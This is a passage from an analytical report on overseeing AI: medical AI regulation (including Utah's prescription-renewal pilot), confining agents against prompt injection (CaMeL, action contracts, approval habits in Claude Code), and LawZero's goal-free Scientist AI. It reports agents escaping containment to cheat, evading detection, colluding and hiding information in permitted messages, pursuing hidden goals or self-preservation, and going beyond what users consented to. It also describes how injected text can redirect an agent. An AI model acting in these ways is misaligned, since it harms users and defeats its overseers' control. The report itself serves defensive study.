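Like Waymo's crash record, a trial result is weaker evidence about later versions of the software. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. There was almost no difference on interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, and under MASAI's rules more cancers would get two readers. But that is a prediction from old images, and the retinal system's fall from 97% to 87.2% is a reason to be careful with such predictions.

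When a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker normally has to return to the FDA with new evidence. The retinal system's maker locked the program before its first trial and ran a new study for the handheld camera. It registered the protocol in advance, recruited patients at eight clinics, and got advice from the FDA on the outcomes and statistics, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

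The other way is a predetermined change control plan, which American law has allowed since the end of 2022. The maker states in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This suits a program that its maker retrains periodically on new images for the same task, but it works much less well for a general language model, because nobody can list in advance everything that might change when a developer replaces the model that a medical service runs on.

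Many uses of language models never reach that stage. American law defines a medical device by its intended use, so a general chatbot can fall outside the definition even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. A law passed in 2016 also exempts some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the basis of its advice themselves. Doctronic is a harder case because it offers a specific medical service directly to patients. The FDA declined to comment on it and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, thought the agency might defer to the states or eventually require authorisation.

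The resulting oversight is lopsided. The FDA asked for a prospective trial of a program that can only refer people to an eye doctor, but has so far left Utah to oversee a program that can send prescriptions for heart drugs to a pharmacy.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah allows companies to test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for twelve months and allows Doctronic's AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

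A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, the renewal goes to a pharmacy, labeled as coming from an AI. Otherwise the case goes to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The service costs $4.

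The agreement lists 192 drugs, including levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an article on a doctor's blog, points out that both need blood tests for safe use. Their inclusion is inconsistent with a report in Medical Economics (2026) that the pilot excludes drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

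Human review shrinks in three phases. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, then check 5 to 10% each month. Becker's and Nonalgorithmic both describe the 250 as a quota for each class of drug, which would make 2,250 patients across the list's nine classes. If 250 is instead the total, it averages 1.3 patients for each of the 192 drugs. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors among those 250 would rule out only a serious error rate above 1.2%.

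The state has moved more slowly than the agreement allows. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in about 72 of every 100 cases and sent the other 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors accepted about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. A second doctor then accepted all but about two. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious with about nine of the 28 cases it sent to a doctor.

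Doctronic's figure of 97% agreement comes from counting a renewal as sound if either doctor accepted it. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. Doctors also disagree with each other, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

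The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, which cover January to September. Patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. The 72% presumably counts only requests that got as far as a decision. In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

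All of these results measure agreement with doctors, which is weaker evidence than patient outcomes. The American College of Physicians made this objection in a letter to the licensing board, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a problem it never asked about. Unlike in MASAI, there is no comparison group, which here would be patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

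The bound itself has a similar weakness. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents showing that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or doctor's notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Waymo's cars had the same trouble with closed lanes. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to health records and weighed that requirement against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is the best argument for the pilot. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. If so, a careful questionnaire may be an improvement. The state has since told the board that it has improved the pilot's requirements on records.

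Hostile users are a separate problem. An outside team that tried to defeat the system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office replied that hard stops protect controlled substances and that the guardrails substantially limit harm to typical users, but the second point does not address hostile users.

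### Who answers for a bad renewal

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who miss it may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move on to phases in which a doctor no longer approves every renewal.

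Responsibility for renewing the wrong drug is less clear with Doctronic than with a doctor. It could fall on the company, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state or the pharmacy. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and the company carries malpractice insurance. But the state also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being named on an AI renewal, and according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, the company's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state says it has had the terms updated to clarify liability. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear on liability, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

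Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors found it overcautious. That may well be right, but the agreement doesn't restart the count of patients towards the next phase when the software changes.

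### Why adoption and evidence come apart

The retinal system did well in its trial but spread slowly, while the Utah service started before anyone had tested it on renewals. Doctronic's application cited its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, which is a different task. The difference in adoption is mostly due to who has to change how they work. A clinic that adopts eye screening must buy a camera, train staff and fit the test into the working day. Once Utah had waived its rules, nobody had to make changes like these, and a patient with a phone and $4 could get the benefit within minutes.

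Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, fit the same pattern. They are among the fastest-spreading AI tools in medicine, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, and the doctors who choose them often have less paperwork as a result. Insurers and regulators, who don't make that choice, worry that the notes also inflate bills by recording more diagnoses.

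Breast screening is somewhere in between, because a public programme that pays for the software also saves the reading time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied German sites that adopted AI before the MASAI trial had reported on interval cancers. A shortage of radiologists makes it harder to justify waiting for such results. Utah's officials and hospitals make the same argument about their own shortages. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). If the alternative is no care, a system with little evidence behind it may be worth trying, but only if someone is collecting more.

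Utah has improved at this. In October it announced agreements with two health systems that involve outside evaluators, along with three more pilots. August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. Both need written approval before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In the third, Nolla Health's AI will write first prescriptions for acne from a list of eight creams and gels. Nolla met the licensing board before it started, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

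A first prescription requires a diagnosis, which a renewal does not, so in that respect Nolla's system has more freedom than Doctronic's. But the likely side effects of acne cream are redness, dryness and peeling, which makes it a good place to start if the aim is to learn how far to trust an AI to prescribe. Utah, however, began with heart drugs and blood thinners in January and did not add acne cream until October.

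## Software agents with restricted permissions

Developers limit most software agents the way Utah limited its prescription service, with rules about what a general model may do. The model can read a contract, write a program and draft an email. Training those abilities out of it would remove what customers pay for, so its makers restrict the agent's permissions instead.

Confinement has to deal with both an agent's own mistakes and attackers who mislead it. Attackers can mislead an agent because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that the agent will follow them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) reports that OWASP, a software-security organisation, considers prompt injection the most significant risk for applications built on agents.

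### Three abilities that are dangerous together

An agent that reads its owner's private mail, browses the web and sends messages can leak the owner's secrets if text on a web page takes control of what it sends. The leak needs all three abilities. Without private data, the agent has no secret to give away. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to address it. And if the agent can't communicate with the outside, it has nowhere to send what it knows. (It could still delete the mail, so removing one ability prevents leaks but not every kind of harm.)

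*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) argues that many harms require a combination of abilities like this, so developers should divide the abilities among several components. One component reads the mail and passes on only a restricted summary. Another reads web pages in isolation, and a third sends messages but receives only approved content. A secret can still escape, but it has to cross an interface between components, where the operator can log, filter, slow or block it.

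However, ordinary work often needs the same three abilities. To answer a supplier's question about an order, an assistant must read the supplier's email, look up the company's records and send a reply. An interface that blocks all such traffic makes the assistant useless for this job, so somebody has to write rules for what the interface may let through.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one set of rules in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their design, CaMeL, uses two language models and a piece of ordinary software called an interpreter. Suppose that a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3 p.m. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe the design, it handles such a request like this:

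1. The first model, the planner, sees the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the message.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
3. The second model, the reader, has no tools. It receives the chat messages and returns only an email address.
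4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the operator's policies. These are small functions that inspect the action, its inputs and their labels, and then allow or refuse it.

A malicious chat message can't add a step to the program, because the planner never reads it, but it can still corrupt a value. The reader might return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the attacker the message meant for Bob. The labels exist to catch this. One example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids direct messages to any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

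That policy would stop the attack but also the honest request, since Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted channel. The operator could accept addresses only from a staff directory, or let the user approve the exception. Both solutions have drawbacks, and many of CaMeL's drawbacks come from choices like this one.

CaMeL's planner must write the code for handling a tool's output before seeing it, while an ordinary agent can look at the output first and then decide how to use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that the system became reasonably useful only after researchers added a full description of each tool's output. It describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems right for a company's own tools, but describing outputs would be harder for an agent that has to deal with unfamiliar websites.

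*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an independent rerun of CaMeL with and without its policy checks. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With them off, injections succeeded. The paper also claims that another design, RANDORI, is almost perfectly secure and as useful as an undefended agent. If others can reproduce that result, the drop in completed tasks is due to CaMeL's policies or planning and is not an unavoidable result of controlling the flow of information.

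Scores like these come mostly from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, banking and travel tasks and plants attacks in what they read. Its flaws affect both usefulness and security scores. In one task described in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has overwritten the bill, so no defence could complete the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a document directed. CaMeL's designers exclude such cases, and it is hard to see how they could do otherwise. When the user tells the agent to follow an untrusted document, a label can show where the instruction came from but not whether the agent should follow it.

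CaMeL's design is better evidence of its security than its test scores are. The separation between planner and reader should hold even against attacks that no benchmark includes, as long as the interpreter works and the operator chose sensible policies. No similar argument shows that CaMeL is useful, so its usefulness can only be measured task by task.

CaMeL also checks each action only when the agent is about to take it. An agent could work for an hour on a security alert and then find at the last step that it may not disconnect the affected computer. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore added a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. Their software translates the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and tests rules such as

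$$\text{Always}\big(\text{isolated}(host) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(host)\big)$$

which requires approval for every computer that the plan disconnects. If some path breaks a rule, the software returns that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. The diagram includes some paths that could never happen, so the check can reject safe plans too.

### Typed action contracts

CaMeL is designed to defend against attackers, while Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, are more concerned with a model that confidently does the wrong thing. They confined an agent inside a business application for managing clients, tasks and invoices. The application's developers write a contract for every action the agent may propose. The contract specifies the action's inputs, how to check them, who has permission, and which of the application's own functions carries out the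 action. The model can't access the database directly.

A request to update John's phone number goes through these steps:

1. The software works out which actions this user may perform and shows the model only those.
2. The model proposes an update, with the client's name and the new number.
3. The software checks the permission again, then the inputs. If something is missing, it lists the missing fields so that the model can ask for them.
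4. It looks up the client. If there are three Johns, it returns all three and changes nothing until the user picks one.
5. If the request involves a sensitive series of actions, it displays them and waits for the user to confirm.
6. The application makes the change through the same code that it uses for manual requests.

Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks with these protections and the same 25 with the permission filter, input checks and confirmation switched off.

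| | Protections on | Protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes to records | 0 | 2 |
| Time per routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |
| Tasks that needed further human input | 8 | 0 |

In both unsafe cases, the agent changed or added to the wrong client's record. The application's ordinary access controls would not block these edits, because the user had permission and the data were valid. This kind of error is easy to overlook in a system that confines an agent only by permissions.

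Surprisingly, the restricted agent also completed more tasks. Sohail and Haider attribute this to the feedback, because an incomplete request produced a list of missing fields with protections on and only a message that the action had failed with them off. Their breakdown implies that five of the six extra completions came from requests with ambiguous names or several steps. Every series of actions that ran without the confirmation pause failed.

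This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the restrictions, because the unprotected agent was the same system with parts switched off, not one designed to work without them. A developer could provide clear error messages, or make the agent wait for one step to finish before starting the next, without limiting what it may do. The result is good evidence that well-designed contracts need not make an agent less useful, but weak evidence that restriction itself makes an agent more useful.

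The evidence on safety is thin too. Sohail and Haider tested their own system in one application, with one model (GPT-4o-mini) and one attempt per task. Both unsafe changes occurred without the protections, but this would happen one time in four even if the protections made no difference. Zero failures in 25 attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 11%. None of the tasks involved a prompt injection. They also report that the agent was 13.5 times faster than a person, but they took the human times from industry benchmarks.

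They reply that repetition would add nothing for the permission filter, since the code enforces it whatever the model writes. That is fair if the code and the contracts are correct. One of their contracts omitted some default values and caused five failed updates in a row. Those failures were harmless, but omitting a permission rule might not be. The check for ambiguous names worked in three cases out of four, and is less dependable because it relies partly on how the model phrases the request.

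### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Hyland and colleagues propose this sort of division as the general pattern for AI. They define a bounded agent as one with limits on its information, computation, authority or available actions, and want to build capable systems out of many such agents. For example, a planner with no power to act sends its plan to a verifier, which checks it before a third agent carries it out. They compare this to the way companies and laboratories divide work. They also suggest that a general model could discover how to do a task and a narrower component could then do it routinely, so that the general model needn't keep all its authority.

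Checking becomes easier because each component has a smaller job. An auditor can ask whether a retrieved document supports a claim, or whether a patch passes its tests, without having to certify everything that a general model might do. But Hyland and colleagues admit that good results for every component don't guarantee a good result for the system. If *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the guarantees for the components and *G* is the property people want from the whole, then in general

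$$P_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge P_n \nRightarrow G$$

Suppose one component may summarise private mail for the planner, and another may send outsiders any text the planner gives it. A secret can then pass from the mailbox to a stranger even though each component follows its own rules. The system as a whole has regained the dangerous combination of permissions, but an auditor who checked the components one at a time would find nothing wrong. CaMeL's labels help here because they stay with the data as it moves. They don't help with agents that collude or that hide forbidden information inside permitted messages, two of the risks that Hyland and colleagues list.

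A checker may also help less than it seems to. If a coding agent introduces a flaw into 10% of its patches and a reviewing agent misses 10% of flaws, 1% of patches get through with a flaw, provided the two agents' errors are independent. If the reviewer tends to miss the kinds of flaws the coder introduces, perhaps because both run on the same model, the figure could be close to 10%. Hyland and colleagues therefore want the two agents to differ in their models, data or tools.

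This is a position paper with no experiments. Its open problems include a fair comparison between divided and single-agent systems, and theorems that would show when guarantees for the parts carry over to the whole. It acknowledges that until someone proves such theorems, modularity is only a rule of thumb and does not guarantee safety.

All of this also requires the operator to control every component. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. Each step leaves the operator with fewer controls. A company can label all the data that its own agents exchange, but it can't make a customer's agent respect the labels.

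### How users loosen the limits

Designers choose the limits, but users can often change them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

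Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, because that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

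The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than this suggests. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In these cases, users were trying to get a program written rather than prevent harm. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks. And users are unlikely to interrupt in time when the harmful action is a single command to delete a database.

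People seem to be less involved in complex tasks, even though there is more to check. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, which is reassuring on average, but Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement.

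Users also loosen the permissions an agent ships with. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Claude Code also has a stricter option, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A safety case based on an agent's default settings may therefore not apply to the agent as people use it.

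### Why approval prompts lose value

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A test of whether users are paying attention has to include a command they should refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use an agent in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so people working on real projects may be more careful. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were equally low at the beginning.

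A little arithmetic shows what an approval is then worth. If a share *d* of commands is dangerous, reviewers catch a share *c* of those, and they approve a share *a* of all commands, the chance that an approved command is dangerous is

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{approved}) = \frac{d\,(1-c)}{a}$$

The table below assumes that 10 in every 10,000 commands are dangerous. The first two rows use the 97% approval rate. The third row is for an automated check that Anthropic tested on the same dangerous commands. It assumes that the check blocks 0.4% of harmless commands, the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' sessions.

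| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Dangerous commands per 10,000 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Person, average | 13.6% | 8.9 |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | 9.8 |
| Automated check | 89% | 1.1 |

After 50 prompts, an approved command is almost exactly as likely to be dangerous as one nobody looked at. The log still records that a person authorised it, which could mislead anyone who relies on the log as evidence of oversight.

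Users are less compliant when Claude Code presents a whole plan, which they reject 39% of the time. Presumably they mostly dislike the approach rather than worry about safety, but they are at least reading the plan. Plans come up less often than commands and concern something the user cares about, which suggests that designers should ask few questions and make them substantial. The confirmation step in Sohail and Haider's system comes close to this because it shows a whole series of actions at once, but approving it could also become a reflex for someone who sees it fifty times a day.

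Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to another model. In August 2026 it made auto mode, which uses this automated check, the default for new sessions on several of Claude Code's plans. The guardrail reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In the study, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having them review every command as well would have added very little.

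But those commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's engineering post, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. When the check missed a case, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

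Anthropic ran or commissioned these tests, which support a change to its own product. The comparison with manual review is convincing mainly because manual review performed so poorly. The check gives weaker assurance than CaMeL's separation or a contract's permission filter because it depends on a model judging each case correctly. It spread quickly because it removes interruptions and doesn't require users to write a policy or contract first.

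### What developers disclose about safety

Someone choosing between agents would need to know what limits each one has and how well those limits work. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched for this information on 30 widely used agents. They looked for eight kinds of safety information per agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the search found no public information about outside testing for 23.

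Basic controls were also poorly documented. Only nine agents had a documented sandbox or similar isolation, and nine had no documented guardrails. Twenty had a documented way for users to pause or stop them, but four that could act on their own had none documented. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all agents at once. Two of the five browser agents gave users little chance to intervene once a task had begun. Companies that sell tools for building agents often left the guardrails to their customers.

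The index covers what developers had published by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so where an entry is blank, the developer may still have done good safety work without publishing it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the record, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Nearly all of these agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so many developers could cite the safety reports for those models. Those reports are of limited use to a customer who relies on confinement, because the permissions, tools and approval settings are part of the agent, not the model. Only four agents had their own safety reports. One was Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight categories. Most of the evidence about approval habits also comes from Claude Code, so nobody outside the other companies can tell whether their users click through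 prompts at the same rate.

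## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is designing a system called Scientist AI that may know and predict anything but has no goals of its own. LawZero aims to limit what the model is inclined to do, whereas permissions restrict only what an agent can reach and data filtering restricts only what a model knows. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. His proposal goes further than tool AI, which computes and leaves the action to people, because he also wants to keep hidden aims out of the computation.

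A series of incidents in 2026 is part of the motive for Scientist AI. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces such dangers to two features of current training. Developers first train a language model to imitate people, so it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people approve of, which favours answers that influence the evaluator. The paper calls the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the model's answers. It proposes a design to avoid implicit agency and argues that the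 design would be safe.

### Labelling claims as claims

The first step is to relabel each record in the training data as one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The relabeled record establishes only that the society made this claim in 2025. The predictor can still give the claim a negligible probability, because it conflicts with most of the other data.

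This labelling lets the predictor treat a claim as evidence to explain, not as text to imitate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it starts out giving a new drug a 50% chance of working. The manufacturer then announces that the drug works. It would announce this 90% of the time if the drug did work, and 60% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.60$$

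so the announcement counts for little. If an independent trial that is right 95% of the time also finds that the drug works, the probability rises to about 97%. A model that had only learned to imitate manufacturers would have been enthusiastic from the start.

### Training towards the posterior

A probability updated on the evidence in this way is called a posterior. For a question *y* in a context *x*, the target is

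$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any evidence, and *D*ₙ is the labelled dataset. The prior should be broad and favour simple explanations. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for all of human knowledge, so developers would train a neural network, the predictor *Q*, to approximate it.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes a set of statements that might explain the evidence. If somebody has claimed that the drug works, the Explainer must include "the drug works" in the set. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system can average over several sets to improve its answer. People can then inspect the statements behind the answer.

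Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and not on the effects those answers will have, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

### No reward for consequences

Training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers therefore must not choose between versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, because a predictor can improve its record by influencing events. They may add those events to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

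Rewarding accuracy alone would not be enough to keep a predictor from pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast affects the odds. If the forecast chance of an upward step is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual chance. A predictor with a hidden goal of reaching 10 could forecast a 75% chance of "up" whenever the number was below 10, and 25% whenever it was above. Every forecast would be perfectly calibrated, and the number would drift to 10 and stay near it.

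Their formal condition, called consequence-invariance, addresses this problem. Roughly, it requires that any two futures be treated equally if the past and the prior give no reason to distinguish them. In the example, up and down are mirror images. A predictor that meets the condition and gives a 75% chance of an upward step from 3 must give a 75% chance of a downward step from −3, so it cannot push towards 10 from every side. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still push towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They require only the training process to meet the condition, because a half-trained predictor will inevitably make some lopsided errors.

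### Blocking an action on predicted harm

Ordinary code around the predictor, the scaffold, decides what to release. People first specify a harmful event. For each answer, the guardrail then asks the predictor how likely that event is if the answer goes out (*p*₁) and if the system abstains (*p*₀). It compares the two in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\ \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

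If Δ reaches a threshold *α*, the system withholds the answer.

The same check can screen another system's actions. Suppose a coding agent is trying to free disk space, and the harmful event is the permanent loss of customer records. The predictor estimates the risk at 0.1% if the agent does nothing, and the operator has set *α* to 1.

| Proposed action | Predicted risk | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
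| Delete the old backups now | 2% | 3.0 | Block |
| Copy the backups, check the copies, then delete the originals | 0.12% | 0.2 | Allow |

Because log-odds measure relative changes, a threshold on Δ alone can allow large absolute increases in risk. An action that raised the risk from 20% to 35% would pass, because Δ is only about 0.8, although it adds far more risk than the blocked deletion. An operator would probably also want a limit on absolute risk.

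The rule also relies on the assumption that abstaining is safe, which is reasonable for a question-answering system but not for Bagiński's robot surgeon halfway through an operation. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail for an agent needs a cautious default action.

Small risks can also accumulate. Ten actions with a Δ of 0.9 would each pass the check, but if the increases added up, together they would raise the risk from 0.1% to 89%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of a whole series of releases as a separate assumption that someone must check for each deployment. They suggest a fixed risk budget for the whole deployment as one remedy.

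### The safety result

The guardrail relies on the predictor's estimates of harm, so the main worry is that training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm and lets a harmful plan through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event, as estimated by the honest posterior, by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that always abstains.

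They then sort all possible predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. Their theorem says that at every step *t* of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band before training, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

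The proof takes a few lines. The chance of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each:

$$\sum_B \Pr(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\,\Pr(B) \le \sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}\,\Pr(B) = C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

The last step works because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem follows by algebra once we assume that training has a limited effect. The bound is small enough to be useful only if dangerous predictors are rare and training does not select for them.

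### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The case for rarity is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gravely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversations, or 10,000 turns in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

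$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But much of the argument's intuitive appeal comes from numbers like this, and a neural network's errors are often far from independent. A predictor that had misunderstood how emotional dependence develops might misjudge most of the 10,000 turns for the same reason. The share could then be closer to 1% than to the figure above. Waymo's cars made the same kind of repeated error at closed freeway lanes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rarity estimate can fail if the harmful errors are ones that the loss barely penalises.

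### Does training select for them?

If developers rewarded a predictor for outcomes in the world, training might well select the rare predictors that produce those outcomes. Bengio and colleagues argue that without such a reward, training could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something else that training selects for.

This is plausible but far from certain. To predict human affairs well, a network must model how people plan and deceive, and a dangerous predictor would need the same knowledge. A trained network may therefore be more likely to be dangerous than a random one with the same loss, though how much more likely is an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the quantities that guide training can identify harmless stand-ins for dangerous predictors within a band. If they can, *C*<sub>bad</sub> may be large.

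Neither quantity in the bound can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Tests of whether a filtered model lacks certain knowledge have the same limitation.

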